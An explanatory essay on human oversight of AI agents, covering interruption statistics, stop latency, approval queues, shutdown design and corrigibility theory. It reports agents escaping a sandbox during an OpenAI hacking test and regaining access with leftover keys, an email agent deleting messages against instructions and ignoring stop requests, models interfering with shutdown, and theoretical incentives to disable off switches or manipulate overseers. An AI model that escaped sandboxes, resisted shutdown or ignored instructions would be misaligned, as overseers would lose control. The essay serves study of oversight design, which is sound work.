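Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. A correction can prevent harm, but the researchers didn't count how many harmful actions people stopped or missed. A model assigned the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations.

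The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That may be right if the agent is doing well. The figures for companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models are more worrying. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where approving each step is harder. Anthropic couldn't see checks customers made later, so the true shares may be higher.

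People may interrupt too late, because an agent can delete a folder in less time than it takes them to read the command.

### Does using agents wear down the skill to oversee them?

Tired reviewers can recover overnight, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them.

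Mitchell and colleagues build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge observed that automation takes over the routine work through which operators keep up their skills, but operators must still take charge when it fails. As the automation improves, they get less practice and are left with harder cases. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with agents. A programmer who no longer writes code herself loses practice in spotting what is wrong with it. She also loses track of what the agent is doing, because it produces more than she can read. She then falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests, or that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes.

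This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. If people learn cues through practice with feedback, a job that no longer gives them that practice should weaken their hunches, even if they remember every fact they could write down.

The evidence that working with AI causes a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the argument for it. Some of it concerns people who handed a task to AI rather than supervising it. One such study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but reduced connectivity during a task doesn't establish that someone has become worse at it. Programmers have also reported finding it hard to stay engaged, which could reflect boredom as easily as declining skill. Schlicker and colleagues cite more relevant evidence, a 2025 observational study that raised the possibility that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI.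 Because the study was observational, any loss could have other causes.

Participants in the Marburg trial had lost confidence after 30 sounds with an increasingly unreliable AI, but they were no less accurate by themselves. This shows that someone can become worse at overseeing an AI without becoming worse at the task itself, though one short session can't show what happens over years. To establish that using AI agents erodes skill, researchers would need to test people without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it.

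Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise and follow as they happen. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't establish that people get worse at it. The rising interruption rate doesn't establish that people adapt either, because it doesn't measure skill, and people who found the tool frustrating probably gave up long before their 750th session.

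If skill declines, the consequences could be serious. In Anthropic's study of expertise, a model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. On a looser measure that included partial success, the figures were about 80% for intermediate to expert users and 60% for novices. An expert who loses some skill may therefore be less affected than a beginner who relies on agents from the start and never gains a working knowledge of the field. Mitchell and colleagues share this worry about beginners.

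Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesize a feedback loop, though they don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing more of it, which makes careless approval more likely, even if no developer intends this. The strength of the loop would depend on what developers count as success. Training only on users' approval could reward an agent for output that gets past inattentive users, while training on whether a payment reached the right supplier would do so much less.

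## Can a person stop a running system in time, and safely?

A reviewer who stays alert and keeps her skills can still stop a system too late. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is and decide to intervene, and then the stop has to take effect. If the system does harm at a steady rate *r* and these four stages take times *t*₁ to *t*₄, the harm done before it stops is *r*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄).

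Suppose a payment program starts sending €2,000 a minute to a fraudster. A clerk notices an odd total after 10 minutes, spends 15 minutes finding out where the money is going, waits 20 minutes for a manager to approve a halt, and then presses a stop button that takes one minute to work. The company loses €92,000. A faster button could save at most €2,000, while letting the clerk halt the program without approval would save €40,000.

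Even the simplest stop can fail just because nobody decides to use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Although the danger was in plain view and the marked stop button was within reach, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing it, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

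### Where the time went in three failures

#### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies incoming objects. It can launch missiles at them automatically or wait for an operator to approve the launch. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members.

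The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The plane had also failed to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

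The crew noticed the object at once, and holding fire would have taken no time. But a minute was too short for them to find out that the label on the screen was wrong. Waiting was also dangerous, since a real missile might have killed them.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew had received an order to ready the launchers, but not to fire. They took this as preparation. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, and the crew lost the chance to decide whether to launch.

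Newer systems may leave even less time. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, software can now cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or seconds, even where a person still makes the final decision.

#### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of mistaken orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, so an old function on that server started running again. The function no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded, and it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

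Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that named the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. But the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits the trades were breaking, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The program kept trading while the technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to send mistaken orders too.

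Knight's staff got stuck trying to understand the fault, but knowing that something was badly wrong would have been enough reason to disconnect the program, as it is for a Toyota worker to pull the cord. The company had no procedure for halting the program when it malfunctioned, and the SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading, so even a needless disconnection would almost certainly have cost far less.

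#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had weeks to stop its agents during a test of its models' hacking ability in the summer of 2026. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, the first alert about this series of tests came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using Artifactory, a software store, as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. They had noticed the problem and understood much of it, so the failure was in deciding what to do. The mistake was harder to see at the time,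 because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, and a network scan may have looked like ordinary behaviour.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began blocking the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. An alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, they connected it to the breach that Hugging Face had already made public. Perez notes that Hugging Face's team had stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI then stopped the running tests quickly but took longer to shut down everything related to them. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down the whole family of experimental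 models, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

On 27 June, OpenAI staff needed a reason to stop, but the company has since changed that default. Its monitoring system is now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

An hour would have been fast enough in this case, since the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. It would have been too slow for Knight Capital and useless to the Patriot crew. OpenAI also says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight, and the people paged would still have had to make a better decision than their colleagues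 did in June.

### When requests arrive faster than people can read them

A request at an approval gate may wait a long time before anyone starts to read it. Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each take 20 actions an hour, and 10% of those 1,000 actions need a person's approval. If a review takes two minutes, each hour's 100 reviews take 200 minutes, so the company needs 3.3 full-time reviewers before allowing for breaks or busy periods.

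Four reviewers who average two minutes per request can handle 120 requests an hour. Even when fewer arrive, some have to wait because several can come at once, and the reviewers can clear the backlog only when they have time left over from new requests. The figures below come from a standard queueing formula for four reviewers, assuming that requests arrive at random and that review times vary around the two-minute average.

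| Agents | Requests per hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 108 | 90% | 4 minutes |
| 57 | 114 | 95% | 9 minutes |
| 59 | 118 | 98% | 29 minutes |
| 60 | 120 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Adding nine agents, an 18% increase, makes the average wait about 15 times as long. With 50 agents, a fifth reviewer would cut the average wait from two minutes to less than half a minute. The formula assumes that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones wait. If each agent pauses until it gets an answer, the queue can never hold more than one request per agent, and the shortage of reviewers leaves agents idle instead.

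Several works from 2026 treat human oversight as a queue of this kind. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, models requests to a fixed number of operators and compares their response time with the reversibility window, the period in which someone can still undo the action. A reviewer who responds after the window closes can no longer veto the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it notification, not control, when an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, since the reviewer can't veto that action either.

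A long queue can also change how people review. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, congestion makes each minute of a reviewer's time more valuable, so she checks only the outputs that look most dangerous and lets moderately risky ones through. If risky outputs become more common as the queue grows, she checks more selectively when she should be checking more. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) similarly assumes that each request uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention, which an attacker could exhaust by flooding her with requests. Both are predictions from models, and Turan presents his as a reason to run a study with people.

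Managers may not anticipate the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure gets past the reviewers. A queue that suddenly clears may be a bad sign. If the average review falls from two minutes to 30 seconds, one person can handle all the requests from 60 agents but may be approving them unread.

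One remedy is to limit what enters the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on reviewers' hours, such as 100 a week, with rules that keep the incoming work below it. A company could apply this to agents by running fewer of them or slowing them down. It could also send fewer actions for review, but then more of the risk would come from actions that nobody checks.

The company must also decide what happens when a request times out. If the action goes ahead, an overloaded approval gate becomes a veto window in which actions proceed unreviewed. Besanson favours refusing by default when operators are overloaded. That is usually safer, though agents that ask again after a refusal will lengthen the queue. Refusal is also the wrong default for an action that prevents harm, such as closing the valve on a leaking tank.

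Late approval can also be dangerous, because the situation may have changed since the agent asked. Suppose a reviewer approves deleting a folder 40 minutes after the request, and a colleague has saved a new file there in the meantime. The software should check that the folder hasn't changed before deleting it.

### Telling an agent to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, let an AI agent called OpenClaw work on her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails without her approval.

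Yue quickly noticed the problem, understood it and decided to stop the agent, but she couldn't do so remotely. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records repeated failed attempts. She wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. In a message quoted in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host".

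Yue suggested that her inbox was too large for the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* connects this with context compaction, in which the software shortens an agent's record of a long session to make room for more text. The shortened record may have left out her instruction to wait. That omission would explain why the agent began deleting emails, but not why her later attempts to stop it failed.

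A language model only produces text, and a separate program turns that text into actions such as deleting an email. Her messages went to the model, while her final action, ending the processes, shut down the program. A message that says "stop" is one more input for the model to weigh, and the model may misread it or receive it after issuing a batch of commands. Perez makes the same distinction between model and program, and points out that the program is conventional software, which people can stop "whatever the model produces".

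A stop control should therefore work even if the model never receives the message. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. This would protect people from a confused agent as well as from one that resists being stopped.

Relying on instructions can also make an agent too easy to stop. In a case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A proper control checks who is using it, but a strict check can delay a real emergency stop. A company might therefore let any employee pause an agent, but let only a few people delete its files or change who controls it.

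### What each control stops

Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. The study found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents left after screening. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while cases such as fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked someone with clear authority to stop it. The incidents are not a random sample and the models may have misjudged some of them, but the result is a reason to look closely at the technical means.

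| Control | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking one action | The action | The agent, which may try another way |
| Pausing the agent | Its next step | Commands and helper agents already at work |
| Withdrawing credentials | New access to accounts and services | Sessions already open, and work on the agent's own machine |
| Ending processes | Programs on one machine | Scheduled jobs and programs on other machines |
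| Cutting network access | Traffic in and out | Work inside the machine, and requests that outside services have already received |

Even a plain "stop" button involves many choices. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), after a stop, the harness (the program that runs a model and carries out its commands) must not start new tools or send new requests to the model. It must also withdraw any open approval requests and stop the agent's helpers.

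Some of the faults it lists are easy to overlook. If someone presses stop while an approval request is open, the harness may tell the model that she refused the action and that it shouldn't try again. If she only wanted time to think, the agent resumes work with a false record of her decision. If she presses stop while the harness is waiting to retry a failed request, the software may treat the stop as another failure. In one harness, a stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause.

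#### Subagents and leftover work

Agents often give part of a job to other agents or schedule a program to run later. Stopping the first agent may not stop the other agents or cancel the scheduled programs. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a coordinated shutdown. The system records everything each agent starts, schedules or delegates, and the agents can't alter the record. When someone orders a stop, a controller uses the record to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and withdraw permissions. A separate program then checks that nothing is still running.

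The order in which a controller shuts things down matters. In one of Lu's examples, a program is set to start a task if the agent's regular signal stops, so the controller has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If the records are incomplete, responders may also have to stop unrelated work to be sure they haven't missed anything.

Saved data can also bring a problem back. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. They used it to create new administrator credentials, according to OpenAI. The agents could make new credentials until someone replaced the key, so deleting the old administrator accounts would not have kept them out.

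A shutdown also can't retrieve what has already left the company. If an agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger, ending every process and revoking every password won't get the list back.

### Why cutting the power can be worse

Engineers dealt with a similar problem in machinery long ago. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes for robot arms:

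- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way, then removes power.
- Category 2 brings it to rest in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

Many machines need power to brake, so cutting the power can make them take longer to stop. Suppose a heavy saw blade takes 40 seconds to coast to a halt, but its motor can brake it in three. Cutting the power immediately (a category 0 stop) would leave a worker whose sleeve has caught near the blade in danger for 37 seconds longer. Schneider Electric warns users to keep people away from a machine while it coasts down. But if the braking controls are faulty, cutting the power may be the only stop that works.

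According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are permitted in an emergency, but category 2 is not. Category 2 leaves the power on, which makes the machine easier to restart but also leaves it able to move.

A sudden stop can be even more dangerous in a larger system. Perez notes that shutting down a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release that operators were trying to prevent, so they have to shut it down in a set sequence. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others on the line.

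The standard covers machines, but its categories also have parallels for AI agents. Ending an agent's processes immediately resembles category 0. Finishing or undoing the current step before ending them resembles category 1, and pausing the agent while leaving its passwords active resembles category 2.

#### Half-finished transactions

Suppose an agent is moving €10,000 between two company accounts, and someone ends its processes after the money has left the first account but before it reaches the second. The accounts are wrong, even though every step the agent took was correct. Databases guard against this with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the program stops halfway, the database restores the earlier state.

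This protection usually covers only one system. An agent that books a flight with one company and a hotel with another can't group the bookings in this way. If someone stops it between the two, a person or program has to book the hotel or cancel the flight, perhaps for a fee.

The order of a task's steps can make a sudden stop less harmful. If an agent moves files by copying them, checking the copies and only then deleting the originals, at least one good copy of each file exists whenever the process stops. If it deletes each original before saving the copy, a stop between those two steps destroys the file.

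Knight Capital also shows that a stopped system may not be in a safe state, one where it does no further harm. When the orders ended, Knight held about $3.5 billion of stock it had never meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of other stock short, which it would have to buy back later at the price at that time, so it was still exposed to price changes. A plan for halting a trading program therefore has to assign someone to deal with the positions it leaves behind.

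A controlled stop needs a time limit, or a faulty system could use the clean-up to keep running. For example, the harness might have ten seconds to reverse an unfinished transfer and save a record before the operating system shuts everything down. Ordinary software should do the clean-up, because handing it to the model would give a suspect agent another ten seconds of access to the accounts.

If the danger is uncertain, a person can start with a milder step than shutting the system down. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends a range of increasingly severe steps, which are slowing an agent down, pausing it, isolating it, and ending it. It also makes whoever controls the agent's computing environment responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, undoing its effects.

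### Delays and permissions that expire

Designers can also give people more time by delaying actions. In the payment program example, the clerk needed 46 minutes to stop the fraud. If the company held every payment for an hour, she could cancel them all before any money left. In general, a delay prevents the harm if it is longer than *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄.

Email programs do something similar when they keep deleted messages in a bin for 30 days. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. A delay avoids part of this problem because the action hasn't happened yet. But a delay is no use for fast trading, where a late action may be worthless or harmful, and like any veto window, it only works if somebody checks the pending action.

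Permissions that expire protect people even when nobody notices a problem. Suppose an agent's access to a customer database ends after 15 minutes unless someone renews it. If the person in charge faints or loses her internet connection, the agent loses access within 15 minutes. Someone who can't reach the agent can also stop it by refusing the next renewal. Perez discusses the same idea for chips that need renewed authorisation to keep working.

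Renewals take up reviewers' attention, however. Fifty agents with 15-minute permissions need 200 renewals an hour, twice the number of requests in the earlier example. At two minutes each, the renewals would occupy almost seven more reviewers, who would probably soon renew everything without looking. A company could instead let a supervisor renew permissions for a group of agents once an hour, or have a program renew them until a person tells it to stop. The second arrangement takes less effort, but the agents would keep running if nobody were there to stop them.

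A permission can also expire during a step that can't be safely interrupted, such as a bank transfer. Before starting such a step, the harness should check that enough time remains, and wait for a renewal if not.

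## Would a capable AI system accept a veto it thinks mistaken?

A stop control outside the model works whether or not the model agrees, but a more capable system might find a way around it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, note that programmers can easily make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. This gets harder when the agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, talking people out of pressing the button, or building another agent without a button.

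An agent with almost any goal gets more of what it is aiming for if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal, so it can have a reason to resist a veto even without a fear of death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a company gives an agent the single goal of paying as many of 200 invoices as it can by five o'clock, and there is a 10% chance that a clerk will stop it after 120. The agent pays 192 invoices on average if it leaves the stop button alone, and all 200 if it disables the button.

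This argument applies to a system that picks the action it expects to best serve a fixed goal. Today's language models do this only roughly. In tests, some current models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though researchers disagree about why.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions that would give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Unlike the invoice agent, their machine aims to do what is best for a particular person, and it isn't certain what that is.

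The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

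Now suppose she errs at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Blocking a good action forgoes a gain of 10, and allowing a bad one causes a loss of 10. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once if *e* is below 0.4. If the machine puts the probability that the action is good at 95%, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so deferring is better only if *e* is below 0.05.

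| | Machine 60% sure | Machine 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 2 | 9 |
| Deferring, person never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Deferring, person errs 5% of the time | 5.5 | 9 |
| Deferring, person errs 20% of the time | 4 | 7.5 |
| Deferring, person errs 50% of the time | 1 | 4.5 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a machine that favours acting should defer only if the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person who errs half the time to lightning, which might also switch the machine off but gives it no information about whether the action was good.

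A machine provably never loses by deferring to a person who is always right, however confident the machine is. But the advantage can be tiny. When the machine is 99.9% confident, deferring to a perfect person is worth 9.99 and acting on its own is worth 9.98, so acting would be worth more if the person erred just over 0.1% of the time.

Refusing to defer can also be the right choice. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car may have a fault, but the toddler couldn't recognise it, so an off switch within reach would only make the journey more dangerous.

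### Would it accept a hunch?

In the game, the machine decides whether to defer before the reviewer answers, but the same figures apply after she vetoes an action. Suppose the machine is 95% sure that each of 1,000 actions is good, 95% of them are good, and the reviewer errs 10% of the time. She stops 45 of the 50 bad actions and 95 of the 950 good ones, so 68% of her vetoes are mistakes. The machine would be right to expect this, and if blocking a good action does as much harm as allowing a bad one, it has a reason to get around her vetoes.

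Most reviewers in the experiments on human oversight err more than 5% of the time, so a capable system may reject vetoes based on intuition. An unexplained veto also gives the system less information. If a reviewer says the payslips are forged, the system has a new fact that it may be able to check, but if the reviewer says only that something felt wrong, it has just the reviewer's record to consider.

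The stakes are rarely equal, however. The machine can use the same break-even formula as a company deciding whether to act on a reviewer's unease. If the machine is 95% sure an action is good and the reviewer errs 10% of the time, it has reason to defer only if a bad action does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a good one does good. It would therefore accept her hunch about deleting a database but not about renaming a file. If her veto only delays a good action, a false alarm does much less harm, and the machine has reason to accept many more of her hunches.

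The danger is that the machine relies on its own estimate of how likely the action is to be bad. Suppose it puts the probability that an action is good at 95%, when only 60% of such actions are good, and the reviewer errs 20% of the time. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, the machine estimates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 7.5, so it acts without deferring. In fact acting is worth 2 and deferring 4, so its overconfidence leads it to choose the worse option.

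Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence warrants strengthens the machine's reason to defer but makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. They summarise the trade-off for a machine whose estimate of an action's value follows a normal curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring over its next-best option is

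Δ = *σ*²*R* − |*μ*|*P*,

where *R* measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and *P* is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. Deferring is therefore most attractive when the machine is unsure and the person responds to what is at stake.

Their model of human error is fairly generous because it assumes people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. With one typical setting, a person wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. Real reviewers also miss rare and serious errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the machine's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics.

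Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit. In their game, the machine can learn about the action's value only from the person. If it could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, collect the information, and then decide for itself.

### A mistake in the machine's goal

The off-switch game assumes that the machine knows which possibilities to consider, even if it doesn't know which one is true. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if a programmer gets this wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general model behind the game, in which a machine learns a person's goals from her behaviour.)

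In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the machine's formula makes it count the −50 as +54. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because its formula ranks that action first in both cases. This leads to disaster 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the largest possible gain.

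Letting the person order a shutdown makes no difference. The machine treats her order as evidence about which case it is in, but it can't learn from that evidence that the formula is wrong. If programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown command, she can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working machine scores 1, a faulty one stops at 0, and the average is 0.9. This protection is lost if the machine can avoid situations where she could give the command.

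*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that researchers have disagreed about whether a machine's freedom to disobey is desirable or a flaw. Those who consider it desirable can cite a theorem by Milli and colleagues, which Carey discusses, that if the machine's beliefs are correct, departing from a person's orders does that person no harm on average. Carey replies that an off switch is meant for cases where the designers' other assurances have failed. It should therefore depend on something much easier to get right than the machine's whole set of beliefs, such as one small, verified piece of code.

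### When each side knows something different

Even a machine with the right goal and correct beliefs may do better by not asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI helps a person delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code written for one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

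| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. The overall average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The AI then bypasses the person on half of the requests, even though it shares her goal and she makes no mistakes in reasoning.

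This result isn't frightening, since the AI still asks before running code that could crash the computer. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the person everything it has observed.

Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person somewhat more information, or letting the person and the agent exchange a limited amount, made the agent defer less under the best plan. A reviewer with two minutes per request will never learn everything an agent has observed, so better explanations may improve results without giving the agent more reason to defer.

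### Learning to avoid interruptions

A machine can also learn to resist interruption by trial and error, without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and learns which ones bring reward. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a worker has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for fetching a box to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

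Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available in it, even if the agent then takes a different one, so it would keep valuing the robot's position outside at 1 (ignoring any discount for delay). Sarsa, another method, uses the action actually taken, so repeated stops would lower its estimate towards 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

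One of those conditions, that the agent keeps exploring, is awkward for a safety device because the button must sometimes fail to interrupt the agent early on. The chance of failure shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

The proof also assumes that the operator gave the agent the right reward, so it doesn't cover a machine whose reward has a sign error. And an agent that learns nothing from interruptions can't learn what a veto might teach it, so the robot will go out in the rain again tomorrow and someone will have to fetch it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the machine accepts being stopped because it learns something from the stop.

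### Accepting a veto without agreeing with it

If a machine accepts vetoes only because it trusts the person's judgement, it will stop accepting them once it trusts its own judgement more. Soares and colleagues wanted a system whose cooperation doesn't depend on whose judgement it trusts more. They called a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its creators' attempts to correct it. Such a system must not deceive them and must preserve their ability to shut it down, and it should repair a broken safety measure or at least report it.

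Uncertainty about its goal isn't enough to make a system corrigible. Soares and colleagues imagine a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction that has to find out what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Penalties for deception don't solve the problem either, because they give the system a reason to look for forms of deception the penalties don't cover.

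Soares and colleagues set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button and otherwise do its job well. It should not prevent people from pressing the button or cause them to press it. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown orders.

The obvious design rewards the agent for its work if nobody presses the shutdown button and for shutting down if somebody does. The second reward is hard to set. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 and there is an even chance that someone presses the button. The agent can persuade people to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort reduces the value of its work by 1. If shutting down is worth *c*, not trying to influence people has an expected value of 5 + 0.5*c*. Persuading them not to press the button is worth 8.1 + 0.1*c*, which is better if *c* is below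 7.75. Persuading them to press it is worth 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which is better if *c* is above 10.25. An agent with a very high *c* might do harm to get itself shut down.

Setting *c* to 10 makes the agent equally well off either way, which researchers call utility indifference. This is an attractive solution for unexplained vetoes because the agent gains nothing by disputing the person's judgement, and would accept a veto however weak the grounds for it.

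But Carey points out that an indifferent agent might gain a little by taking the button apart and using its components for something else, and it would have no reason not to. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore also requires the AI to want to preserve the button, even if it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five of their requirements and left the problem open.

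*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that no single reward can meet all five across a broad class of situations, including ones in which the agent can tamper with its own reward. It proposes several goals in strict order instead. The agent compares two plans on safety first and considers the task only if they tie, so no gain on the task could justify disabling the off switch. Programmers would still have to define the safety goals correctly, and a sign error there could be as harmful as the one in Carey's example.

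*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and gives the AI the goal of being shut down. If such an AI escaped human control, it would shut itself down, which would also warn people that it had become dangerously capable. The main objection, which also applies to a very high *c*, is that the AI might manipulate people into stopping it. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

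### Vetoes over plans chosen to look good

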